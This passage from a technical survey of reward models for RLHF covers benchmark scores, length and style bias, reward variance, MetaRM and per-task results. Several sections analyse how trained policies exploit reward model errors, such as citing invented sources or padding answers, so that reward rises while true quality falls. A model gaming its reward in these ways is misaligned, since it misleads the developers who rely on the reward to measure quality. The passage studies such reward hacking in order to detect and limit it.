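| Training data | Pairs only | Joint, pairwise layer | Ratings only | Joint, ratings layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 pairs, UltraFeedback ratings | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| 40,000 pairs, HelpSteer2 ratings | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |

Joint training helped both layers. The jointly trained pairwise layer beat the best version of hidden-state regularisation by 1.3 and 1.5 points. These leads are small for a benchmark of this size, and the joint model also had more data, while hidden-state regularisation used no ratings.

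Regression on ratings alone does far worse here than the pairwise loss, which looks like the reverse of the previous experiment. Much of the difference may come from how each team combined the ratings. Zhang and colleagues took a simple average in this test, which rewards long, complicated answers because HelpSteer2 also rates complexity and verbosity. With tuned weights, Ahrabian and colleagues got 64.6 from HelpSteer2 ratings on the same Gemma model, close to the 65.4 from joint training. Mistral 7B scored 66.0 with ratings alone, 77.6 with tuned weights and 79.9 with joint training. A developer should therefore tune the weights before concluding that ratings need help from preference pairs.

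### What the benchmarks measure

Scores on RewardBench, the oldest of the common benchmarks, are now close to the maximum. By late 2024, Liu and colleagues had reached 96.8 with an unreleased model and said they couldn't tell whether this reflected overfitting or a better reward signal. RewardBench's labels seem sound. Ahrabian and colleagues had three annotators judge 50 of the pairs that their best models most often got wrong, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's label for 98% of them.

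RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. This format alone lowers scores, because a model with an independent 90% chance of scoring the correct answer above each wrong one would get only 73% of these prompts right.

| Domain | Prompts | What it tests | Best score in the 2025 leading model |
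|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spotting false statements | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeying rules such as avoiding a letter | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Correct solutions to open-ended questions | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Refusing or complying when appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Staying on the topic of the request | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Treating equally correct answers alike | 81.2 |

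The ties domain is useful for judging a margin loss, because a model trained with a loss that pushes all scores apart could do well on pairs and badly on ties. When a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model scores "red" and "green" about equally and both well above "brown". Malik and colleagues check that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and that the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

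The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so the 102 prompts in the ties domain count as much as the 495 in the focus domain. For the leading model, the standard error is about 3.7 points on precise instructions and about 1.1 overall, when we treat the ties score as if it were a simple proportion.

*Skill-RM* (2026) gives results from June 2026 for RewardBench 2 and for two benchmarks from earlier sections, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They include its own method, a generative judge that works from a packaged set of evaluation instructions and resources:

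| Model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Scalar | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1, Qwen 32B | Generative | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.1 |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5 27B | Generative | 85.0 | 91.5 | 82.1 |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5 122B | Generative | 82.9 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

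Generative judges no longer clearly score below scalar models, but the best of them still score about the same as an 8-billion-parameter scalar model from 2025. The table doesn't show which loss is best, because the models also differ in data, size and base model. The two Skywork models differ by almost 6 points on RewardBench 2 and 10 on RM-Bench, and the base model alone might account for that difference.

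Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even for the same model. *Skill-RM* reports a RewardBench 2 score of 67.3 for OpenRubrics' 8-billion-parameter judge with a vote of five, while *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports 54.4, averaged over three runs. A developer should therefore run every candidate through the same evaluation code.

Other benchmarks are larger or more specialised. The one in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) has 18,593 prompts, which reduces sampling error. *RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models generalise across diverse preferences, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) is for models that adapt to individual users. The last two suit context-aware reward models better than a benchmark with one fixed winner per prompt. How well any of these benchmarks predicts the quality of a trained policy is a separate question.

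### When style or length decides the score

A reward model that prefers longer answers can score well on a test where the better answer is usually longer, so which of two models scores higher can depend on the mix of test pairs. Suppose model A ranks 90% of pairs correctly when the better answer is longer but only 50% when it is shorter, while model B ranks 75% of both kinds correctly. If the better answer is longer in 70% of the test pairs, A scores 78% and B scores 75%. If it is longer in half of them, A scores 70% and B still scores 75%.

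RM-Bench can reveal a reward model's preference for richer style because the correct answer has the richer style in its easy pairs and the wrong answer has it in its hard pairs. A model that judged only style would get 100% of the easy pairs right, 50% of the normal ones and none of the hard ones, for an average of 50%. The average doesn't show this pattern, so developers should look at the three scores separately.

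Changing the training data can reduce the problem without a new loss. Skywork's collection includes about 8,500 pairs in which the rejected answer is well written but contains a specific error. These pairs and the other changes to the data raised Gemma 2 27B's hard chat score from 71.7 to 91.4, while the best alternative loss added 0.4.

The simplest check for length bias in a developer's own test set is to score every answer by its word count alone. If word count ranks 65% of pairs correctly, a reward model with 70% accuracy may have learned little more than to prefer longer answers. The developer should then report accuracy separately for pairs in which the better answer is longer and pairs in which it is shorter. If a new loss raises accuracy when the better answer is longer and lowers it when the better answer is shorter, it has probably strengthened the model's preference for length,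 even if overall accuracy went up.

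## Checking that a better reward model gives a better policy

A reward model that ranks more held-out pairs correctly can still train a worse policy. The held-out answers are fixed, while the policy generates new answers that change as it learns. Pairwise accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but the size of the reward gap affects how fast and how far the policy moves. Policy training also favors answers with high scores, so it can amplify reward model errors that are too rare to affect accuracy.

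### Equal accuracy, different spread

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers. The starting policy writes the excellent, good and fair ones equally often, and practically never writes the nonsense one. Two reward models rank all four correctly, on the same scale from 0 to 10:

| Reward model | Excellent | Good | Fair | Nonsense | Variance over the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10.7 |
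| B | 10 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0 | 0.007 |

Both reward models have a pairwise accuracy of 100%. But model B uses almost its whole scale to score one answer, which the policy never produces, far below the others. It gives nearly equal scores to the three answers that the policy does produce.

If the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer, the gradient for answer i is

πᵢ · ( rᵢ − average reward )

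where πᵢ is the answer's probability. For the excellent answer this is 1.33 under model A and 0.033 under model B. One training step of size 1 raises the probability of that answer from 33% to 75% with A, but only to 34% with B.

More steps would not close the gap, because the KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves. With λ = 1, the best policy writes the excellent answer 98% of the time under A and 37% under B. Dividing λ by 40 for B would make the two percentages equal on this prompt, but the penalty would be far too weak on any prompt where B separates the answers well.

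GRPO's normalisation would give the three answers the same advantages under both models. This helps if B's small score gaps are right, but if they are mostly random noise, GRPO magnifies it.

### Reward variance as a second measure

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version of this result. They consider the variance of the reward over the starting policy's own answers, averaged over the training prompts. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

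(variance)^(−1/3)

so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's score. For simplified policies with a separate parameter for each answer, they also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow. An almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it scores one good answer far above the rest.

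Their main experiment used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, and varied how many of the pairs contained answers from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed its scores. All scores were on a common scale, so a larger variance means better separation, not just larger numbers.

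| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

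The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Models that did well on UltraFeedback answers but badly on the policy's own answers were poor for training the policy and tended to cause over-optimisation.

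After one epoch, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from about half a dozen reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy. Accurate models also reached a given true reward with less divergence from the starting policy.

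High reward variance did not guarantee a better policy either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true reward. The best reward model also differed between starting policies.

A margin that widens every gap between scores by the same factor adds nothing once the scores are normalised, so a margin helps only if it separates the policy's own answers better. A contrastive reward leaves the variance of rewards within each prompt unchanged.

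### Do benchmark scores predict policy results?

Whether a better reward model gives a better policy depends on how the developer uses it. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, and the models' average results on seven tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Only the order of the scores a model gives the answers matters when picking the best one.

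They then trained policies by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a comparable policy trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all brought the policy to roughly the DPO level, provided they suited the policy. If such a wide range of scores makes so little difference, a one-point gain from a new loss probably won't improve the policy noticeably.

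Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a good reward model's training recipe on their own base model instead of downloading the model itself.

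Benchmarks closer to the intended use seem to predict policy results better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports GRPO runs with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy results, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural knowledge and preferences, explained more than 60%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on the policy's training prompts predicted the policy's improvement much better than accuracy on RewardBench 2, which correlated negatively with improvement. For policies that should suit individual users, *Personalized RewardBench* claims that its benchmark is more closely linked to both best-of-n and PPO results than other benchmarks are.

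Accuracy also doesn't measure how a reward model reaches its verdicts. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed on independent tests while the other kept improving.

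Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare each judge's written reasons with reference reasons. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. It might, for example, correctly prefer a comforting answer but cite its bullet points as the reason. The share of pairs with both a correct verdict and sound reasons correlated with policy results at 0.92 to 0.96, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone.

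Those correlations cover only about seven judges, so a single collapsed run can dominate them. Gemini also wrote the reference reasons. A scalar reward model doesn't output reasons, so the closest equivalent measure is its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs.

### How a policy finds rare errors

Suppose 99% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt have a true quality of about 4, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other 1% cite an invented source. They are worth 0, but the reward model scores them 8. Only about 2% of random pairs mix the two kinds, so pairwise accuracy can still be 98%. The best policy under the KL penalty looks like this:

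| Policy | Answers with an invented source | Average score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 1% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| λ = 1 | 36% | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| λ = 0.5 | 97% | 7.9 | 0.1 |

In each successive row of the table, the score improves while the answers get worse. If the reward model's errors grow along with the spread of its scores, a wider spread causes this failure sooner, as a smaller λ does.

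Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (October 2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, looked for the same pattern in story writing. They trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories. "Answer-Only" judges learned by supervised training, while "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning. They then trained policies with online DPO, in which a judge compares two new answers from the current policy at each step. They used Gold, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, as a proxy for true quality.

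The Thinking judges agreed with Gold more often at every size, but policies trained with the Answer-Only judges reached the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their average lead was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Training a judge for longer could also lead to a worse policy. One Thinking judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

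One run with a Thinking judge shows over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating under its own judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its Gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable. Single readings are also noisy. Between steps 450 and 460 alone, this policy's Gold rating fell from 577 to 502, while that of a policy trained with an untuned Thinking judge rose from 414 to 542.

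Raychev and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge differ in training method as well as format. Only five of the eight leads were clearly above zero, even before allowing for variation between training runs. Gold is an Answer-Only judge from the same model family and may share preferences with the judges that did best. When another Qwen3 model compared the policies' best checkpoints, the Answer-Only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from an Answer-Only policy's peak opened with the same line. The study is good evidence that the order of judges can change between testing and training, but weak evidence about which kind of judge leads to better stories.

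### MetaRM

If a reward model stops separating the policy's answers as they change, one remedy is to retrain it with those answers. MetaRM, which Wang, Zheng and colleagues proposed in January 2024, does this without new labels. Each update has four steps:

1. Score k answers from the current policy to the same prompt, and measure how far apart the scores are:

   J = (2/k²) · Σᵢ<ⱼ σ( |rᵢ − rⱼ| )

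2. Take a temporary step that increases J: θ′ = θ + η · ∇J(θ).
3. Using the temporary parameters θ′, compute the gradient of the ordinary pairwise loss L on the old labelled pairs.
4. Go back to the original parameters and apply that gradient: θ ← θ − α · ∇L(θ′).

Here η and α are step sizes. The policy then trains on the updated reward model, writes new answers, and the cycle begins again.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues say that this makes the reward model learn more from the old pairs that help to separate the new answers, but the arithmetic suggests that it gives more weight to the old pairs that spreading the new answers' scores would damage. An old pair with a reward gap of 1 has a force of 0.27. The force falls to 0.12 if the temporary step widens the gap to 2, and rises to 0.50 if the step closes the gap. In a reward model that is linear in its parameters, this reweighting is the method's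 only effect. A neural network can behave differently, and the team did find much larger score differences between new answers after MetaRM training.

The policies improved considerably. These are the percentages of wins, ties and losses against ordinary PPO:

| Task | GPT-4 | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 54 / 31 / 15 | 58 / 24 / 18 |
| Helpful dialogue | 65 / 30 / 5 | 67 / 28 / 5 |
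| Summaries | 62 / 7 / 31 | 54 / 19 / 27 |

The leads are too large to be due to chance, even though each dialogue test used only 100 prompts. They may still overstate the method's benefit, because the comparison used MetaRM's best round, which came after several rounds of PPO. A fairer control would give the plain reward model the same number of rounds. For summaries, the human evaluations are a better guide than GPT-4's, because GPT-4 was asked which answer was less harmful, and its instructions didn't mention accuracy or coverage.

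The gains did not last. GPT-4's win rates against the supervised starting model peaked and then fell:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 44% | 65% | 69% | 64% | – |
| Helpful dialogue | 39% | 62% | 73% | 67% | – |
| Summaries | 51% | 55% | 67% | 78% | 72% |

Each drop is small enough to be chance, but human judges recorded one at the same point in all three tasks. In round four of the dialogue experiment, the reward kept growing while perplexity rose and then fell slightly. The team took this as a sign that the reward was no longer reliable.

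The out-of-distribution tests used prompts from Oasst1, a collection of assistant conversations, and from PKU-SafeRLHF. MetaRM still beat both the supervised model and ordinary PPO, though by somewhat less than on familiar prompts. The reward model's training had included unlabelled answers to prompts from these sources, so the tests measure adaptation to a known new domain and provide little evidence about prompts that nobody anticipated.

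### Can spreading scores amplify errors?

Increasing J can reinforce the reward model's mistakes, because J does not depend on which answer is better. If a false answer scores 1.2 and a correct one 1.0, increasing J widens the gap in favor of the false one. This effect is strongest when the two scores are close, which is where the reward model is most likely to have the order wrong. The old pairs offer some protection, but only against mistakes that resemble something in them.

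Suppose the reward model correctly ranks 60% of the answer pairs sampled from the current policy, and the reward gaps are about the same size in all of them. Doubling every gap doubles both the push toward better answers and the push toward worse ones. The policy changes faster, as it would with half the KL penalty, but the rankings it is trained on are no more accurate. Widening the gaps helps only if the reward model also becomes more accurate on the policy's answers, or if it already ranked those answers correctly but scored them too close together.

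A developer can check this by having people label about 200 pairs of answers from the current policy, then measuring the reward model's accuracy and the average gap between the two answers' scores before and after the update. If the gap grows but accuracy doesn't, the update has mostly increased the scale of the scores.

New labels are a safer remedy where the budget allows. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of policy-written pairs from 0% to 75% nearly doubled the variance, from 0.314 to 0.616, and raised accuracy on the policy's answers from 58.7% to 65.6%. Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers fell by only 3 points at 75% but by 13 at 100%, so it is better to keep some of the old pairs.

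### A checking procedure

Best-of-n sampling is the check that needs the least compute. The developer draws 16 answers from the starting policy for each of several hundred prompts, takes each reward model's highest-scoring answer from the first 2, 4, 8 and 16, and has an independent judge compare these picks. If the judged quality stops rising between 4 and 16 while the reward model's score keeps climbing, the reward model has errors that policy training will exploit. The same samples show how well each model separates the policy's answers from one another.

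Passing the best-of-16 check is not enough, because best-of-16 produces a KL divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, and a policy run may go much further. The check also ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. The developer should therefore use each reward model that passes to train a policy in a short run, with the same starting model and prompts. The rewards should be on a common scale, and the developer should try about three values of λ for each reward model and repeat the best setting with several seeds. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence as well as at equal training time shows whether a reward model leads to a better policy or only speeds up training.

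The judge must be independent of the reward model, so it should come from a different model family and be trained on different preference data. People should judge at least a sample of the comparisons. Each pair of responses should appear in both orders, and the instructions should specify the quality that matters for the task. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power takes about 190 comparisons, excluding ties, and detecting 55% takes about 780.

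The test prompts must not have been used to train either the reward model or the policy. One set should come from the intended users and another from a source unlike the training data, since a reward model can improve on the first set and fail on the second.

Length needs its own control. The developer can fit

P(new policy wins) = σ( a + b · extra length )

to the judge's verdicts, where a measures the lead at equal length. If a is 0 and b is 0.2 per 100 words, a policy that writes 160 words more than its rival will win about 58% of comparisons on length alone. The correction can also remove a real advantage, because some questions need a longer answer, so both figures are worth reporting.

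During the run, several signs suggest that it is time to stop:

- The reward rises while the independent win rate falls at two or more checkpoints in a row. One bad reading can be noise.
- KL divergence suddenly speeds up, or perplexity begins to swing, as happened with the reward models trained on noisy labels.
- Answers grow steadily longer or start to share the same opening.
- Skills outside the reward get worse. In one of Lai and colleagues' runs, scores on two tests of open-ended chat rose sharply while the score on a 2025 maths competition fell from 67.6 to 58.3.

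The developer then goes back to the last checkpoint before the decline. The final comparison with the plain reward model's policy needs prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint.

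## Results for question answering, summarisation, dialogue and code

A change that improves a reward model on average can make it worse at one task. On RM-Bench, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model scored 70.8 overall with the adaptive scoring layers of Miao and colleagues, compared with 67.6 with the usual last-token scoring. Its maths score rose by 8.3 points, but its code score fell by 6.0. Developers therefore need evidence for their intended task, and need to know whether that evidence comes from scoring fixed answers or from training a policy.

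### Question answering

A good answer to a factual question is correct. If the question comes with source passages, the answer should also make only claims that the passages support, and state when they don't settle the question. Retrieval-augmented generation systems search for passages and then write an answer from them.

A plain pairwise reward model can't look anything up, so it may score a confident false answer above a hesitant true one. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Does Context Matter?* of a question about which team has the first pick in this year's NBA draft, with a passage about the 2015 draft. Both answers name the Minnesota Timberwolves, but one also includes an equally fluent claim, unsupported by the passage, that the Los Angeles Lakers have the first pick in 2018.

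Retrieved passages are usually part of the prompt, so even a plain reward model receives them, but it may not use them well. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested 45 reward models and judges on 1,485 pairs with passages in the prompt. Four commercial language models rated the answers, and the team dropped those on which the ratings conflicted. The resulting labels correlated with human labels at 0.84. The best model, a 70-billion-parameter critic from Skywork, ranked 78.3% of pairs correctly.

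Three of the other models started from Llama 3.1 8B. One is Skywork's reward model with the plain loss, and the other two use hidden-state regularisation and the General Preference Model:

| Reward model | Overall | General questions | Several steps | Citations | Abstaining | Conflicting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (plain) | 70.1 | 74.8 | 68.3 | 59.2 | 71.9 | 76.1 |
| Hidden-state regularisation | 71.9 | 77.1 | 70.9 | 59.6 | 78.8 | 66.3 |
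| General Preference Model | 65.7 | 66.0 | 67.0 | 60.0 | 58.5 | 67.4 |

All three models scored about 60% on citations, where the worse answer cites too much or too little. Guessing would score 50%. The regularised model's overall lead over the plain one is within sampling error, and the three models may differ in their training data. Jin and colleagues found that models with higher scores picked better answers in best-of-n sampling, which is encouraging, but this doesn't test policy training.

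Xu and colleagues' benchmark has 2,000 pairs of answers and applies four criteria in a fixed order: whether a refusal is justified, faithfulness to the passage, completeness, and conciseness. A judge sees each pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and must pick the better answer both times, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The table gives March 2025 results for OpenAI's o1, which had the best average at 55.3%, and SFRJudge-70B, the best of the specially trained judges at 51.4%.

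| What the better answer does | o1, questions | o1, summaries | SFRJudge, questions | SFRJudge, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers when the passage allows it | 96.0 | – | 87.6 | – |
| Refuses when the passage lacks the answer | 48.4 | – | 32.4 | – |
| Stays faithful to the source | 84.4 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 54.8 |
| Covers more of what matters | 48.4 | 63.7 | 40.8 | 53.4 |
| Leaves out what doesn't | 15.3 | 27.0 | 44.7 | 36.1 |

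o1 was good at spotting needless refusals but much worse at recognising justified ones. Its 15.3% on concise answers is below chance, which suggests a steady preference for the longer answer. In those pairs, the worse answers averaged 281 tokens and the better ones 116.

Skywork's 70-billion-parameter critic scored 74.2% on abstaining in Jin and colleagues' test, but only 11.2% on justified refusals in Xu and colleagues' test. The second test is stricter because the judge must be right in both orders, but that can't explain the whole gap. A judge that scores 11.2% this way can be right in at most 55.6% of single comparisons, which is still well below 74.2%. The questions and the wording of the refusals also differ, so a developer should test refusals on questions from the actual product.

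A reference answer supplies the facts that a reward model lacks, so the model only has to compare two texts. Counting the words they share can mislead. If the reference is "The treaty was signed in 1648 after five years of talks", an answer that changes only the year to 1684 shares 10 of its 11 words, while the correct answer "1648" shares one. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests for language models that read long texts, avoids counting words for this reason. It gives GPT-4o the question, the reference and the answer, and GPT-4o judges fluency separately from correctness.

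The method of Gupta and colleagues can use a reference both when a language model writes the criteria and when a judge scores the answer. In the version that trains smaller models, the model that writes the criteria also reads the answer being scored. This model could then write criteria that suit that answer instead of the question, so it is safer to fix the criteria before it sees any candidate answers.

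For trained policies, the best evidence is still the medical experiment with rubrics, which had no plain pairwise reward model for comparison.

### Summarisation

A good summary is faithful to its source, covers the main points and leaves out the rest. A reward model can score fluency from the summary alone, but to detect a wrong name or a reversed cause and effect, it has to compare the summary with the source, which may be long. It can therefore learn to reward fluent, detailed summaries without learning to check their accuracy.

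The faithfulness scores in the table above fit this explanation. o1 scored 84.4% on answers, whose sources averaged 414 tokens, and 59.2% on summaries, whose sources averaged 1,754. Accuracy also tended to fall with longer sources across the benchmark. But the errors in the summaries may also be subtler, because the unfaithful summaries came from datasets in which people had marked errors, while a language model had been prompted to write many of the unfaithful answers.

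MiniCheck, a specialised 7-billion-parameter model that detects unsupported statements, might do better than o1 on faithful summaries, where it scored 70.4%. However, it scores each summary separately, so the order can't affect it and random guessing would score 50% instead of 25%. o1's accuracy in single comparisons could be from 59.2% to 79.6%, so MiniCheck may not be more accurate. MiniCheck also scored only 20.4% on justified refusals, possibly because a passage contains no statement that supports "the passage doesn't answer this".

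A developer who scores several criteria separately still has to combine them. A weighted average allows good coverage to make up for false statements. Suppose faithfulness, completeness and conciseness have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

| Summary | Faithful | Complete | Concise | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

B wins although it contains more unsupported material, whereas A would win under Xu and colleagues' fixed order. If each criterion is a yes-or-no check, weights of 4, 2 and 1 produce that order in a single score, because a faithful summary that fails the other two checks gets 4 and an unfaithful one that passes both gets 3. Graded scores don't guarantee the order, because a difference of 0.1 in faithfulness adds only 0.4 to the total, which the other two criteria can outweigh.

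When Xu and colleagues gave judges only the relevant criterion instead of the full procedure, average accuracy rose only slightly, with the largest gains for conciseness and justified refusals. They also used GPT-4o to check, from the explanations of six of the models, whether correct verdicts rested on the right criterion. Counting only the verdicts that did lowered accuracy by about 20 points on average. The drop was larger for completeness and conciseness than for faithfulness.

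*RAGBench* (2024) fine-tunes DeBERTa, a small language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, to produce several scores at once. One output layer estimates which parts of the source are relevant, another which parts the answer used, and a third which parts of the answer the source supports. The training labels mark whole sentences, so a developer could see which sentence caused a low score. The evaluator is for question answering, but the same design would suit a reward model for summarisation.

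In summarisation, policies trained with MetaRM and with contrastive rewards both had higher win rates than ordinary PPO, but win rates don't measure whether the summaries became more faithful. A fair test of a summarisation reward would count unsupported claims and missing main points separately, in summaries of similar length.

### Dialogue

Dialogue has more policy results than the other three tasks, mostly from HH-RLHF. People's aims also conflict most openly in dialogue. For example, a model should refuse a request for a bomb recipe but not one for a cake recipe. If the two kinds of request are equally common and a refusal is worth 2 points for the bomb recipe and −2 for the cake recipe, its average value is zero. A reward model has to learn how the value depends on the request.

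Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tried to help by adding four measurements of the answer to the reward model's input: its length, whether it refuses, a toxicity score, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt. The score is

r(x, y) = w · h + φ · f + interaction terms

where h is the network's internal representation of the text, f holds the four measurements, and w and φ are learned weights. The interaction terms let a measurement count differently for different texts. The loss is the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

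They tested ten language models on HH-RLHF, and pairwise accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points in every case. The best model, a DeBERTa reward model, gave these results:

| Input | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.72 |
| Text and refusal | 0.74 |
| Text and length | 0.75 |
| Text and similarity | 0.77 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.78 |
| Text and all four | 0.83 |

These gains are surprisingly large, given that chosen and rejected answers barely differed on any of the measurements. The chosen answers were only 16 characters longer on average, both groups had a refusal rate of 72% to 73%, and their similarity scores were almost identical. Oprea and Bâra argue that the measurements work in combination, and the refusal example shows how a measurement with no average effect can still be useful. But the four separate gains add up to 16 points and the combined gain is 11, so the measurements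 seem to overlap more than they reinforce one another.

The final accuracy of 0.83 is also close to the ceiling set by wrong labels. In two of the earlier estimates, about 15% and 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, so a model that always picked the better answer would match the recorded choice about 85% or 75% of the time. A model can exceed this ceiling by learning the annotators' systematic mistakes, but 0.83 is high enough for a small model to warrant an independent repeat with several seeds and a check for leaks between training and test data.

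A refusal rate above 70% is suspicious too, because many HH-RLHF prompts are harmless. The detector may flag too many replies as refusals, or it may have processed whole conversations instead of final replies. The second possibility would also explain the near-identical similarity scores, because both conversations in a pair are the same except for the final reply.

Oprea and Bâra didn't train a policy, and the length and similarity inputs could be easy to exploit. If the learned weight on length were 0.5 points per 100 words, a policy could gain a point by adding 200 words of padding. It could also raise the similarity score by repeating the question. One safeguard is to train the reward model with the length input, then hold that input constant when scoring the policy's answers. This removes the direct reward for length, although the text representation may still favour long answers.

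Two of their examples show other limits of the data. In one, a user asks for pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The chosen answer suggests tricking a gullible person into handing over a wallet or phone, and the rejected one suggests filling a locker with dog poop. Ordinal ratings would help here because they can mark both answers as bad.

In the other example, the assistant has already recommended alcohol as a regular part of the user's diet. Both final replies follow this history, so the label doesn't measure the quality of the earlier advice. Scoring single replies also undervalues clarifying questions. Suppose a guess scores 4 points now and the next reply scores another 4, while a question scores 2 now and leads to a reply that scores 8. The guess has the higher immediate reward, but the question has the higher total, 10 to 8. A developer who cares about long conversations therefore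 needs to compare whole conversations, at least in the final test.

Context may help to judge whether an answer is harmful. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports results for safety judges, not policies, that were given extra information explaining the user's request. This information consistently improved their judgements on one dataset, NovelPrompts, but had no significant effect on another, MultilingualPrompts. Irrelevant information barely changed most judges' results. So extra context seems fairly safe to add, but the benefit depends on whether the requests are ambiguous without it.

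### Code

A good program works, and other people can read and change it. Automatic tests can check whether it works when they exist and cover enough cases, but they don't check readability or design. A reward model could assess both, but it scores the program without running it, so it can miss an error as small as one wrong character.

General-purpose reward models are weak at judging code. On RM-Bench's code pairs, Miao and colleagues list accuracies of 54.5% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 56.9% for a model trained with hidden-state regularisation, compared with 50% for guessing.

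In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for code with the plain pairwise loss. GPT-4o-mini rewrote existing programming questions and proposed about 20 tests for each. A stronger model then wrote one solution per question, and the team deleted every test that this solution failed. This removes many incorrect tests, but if the solution has a bug, it also removes the correct tests that would catch the bug. The final set has about 87,000 questions, with an average of 16 tests each.

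The share of tests a program passes measures its quality, so it could serve as preference strength. The team used it to select pairs in which the chosen program passed more than 80% of the tests, the rejected program passed at least one, and the chosen program led by more than 40 percentage points. This gave about 300,000 pairs.

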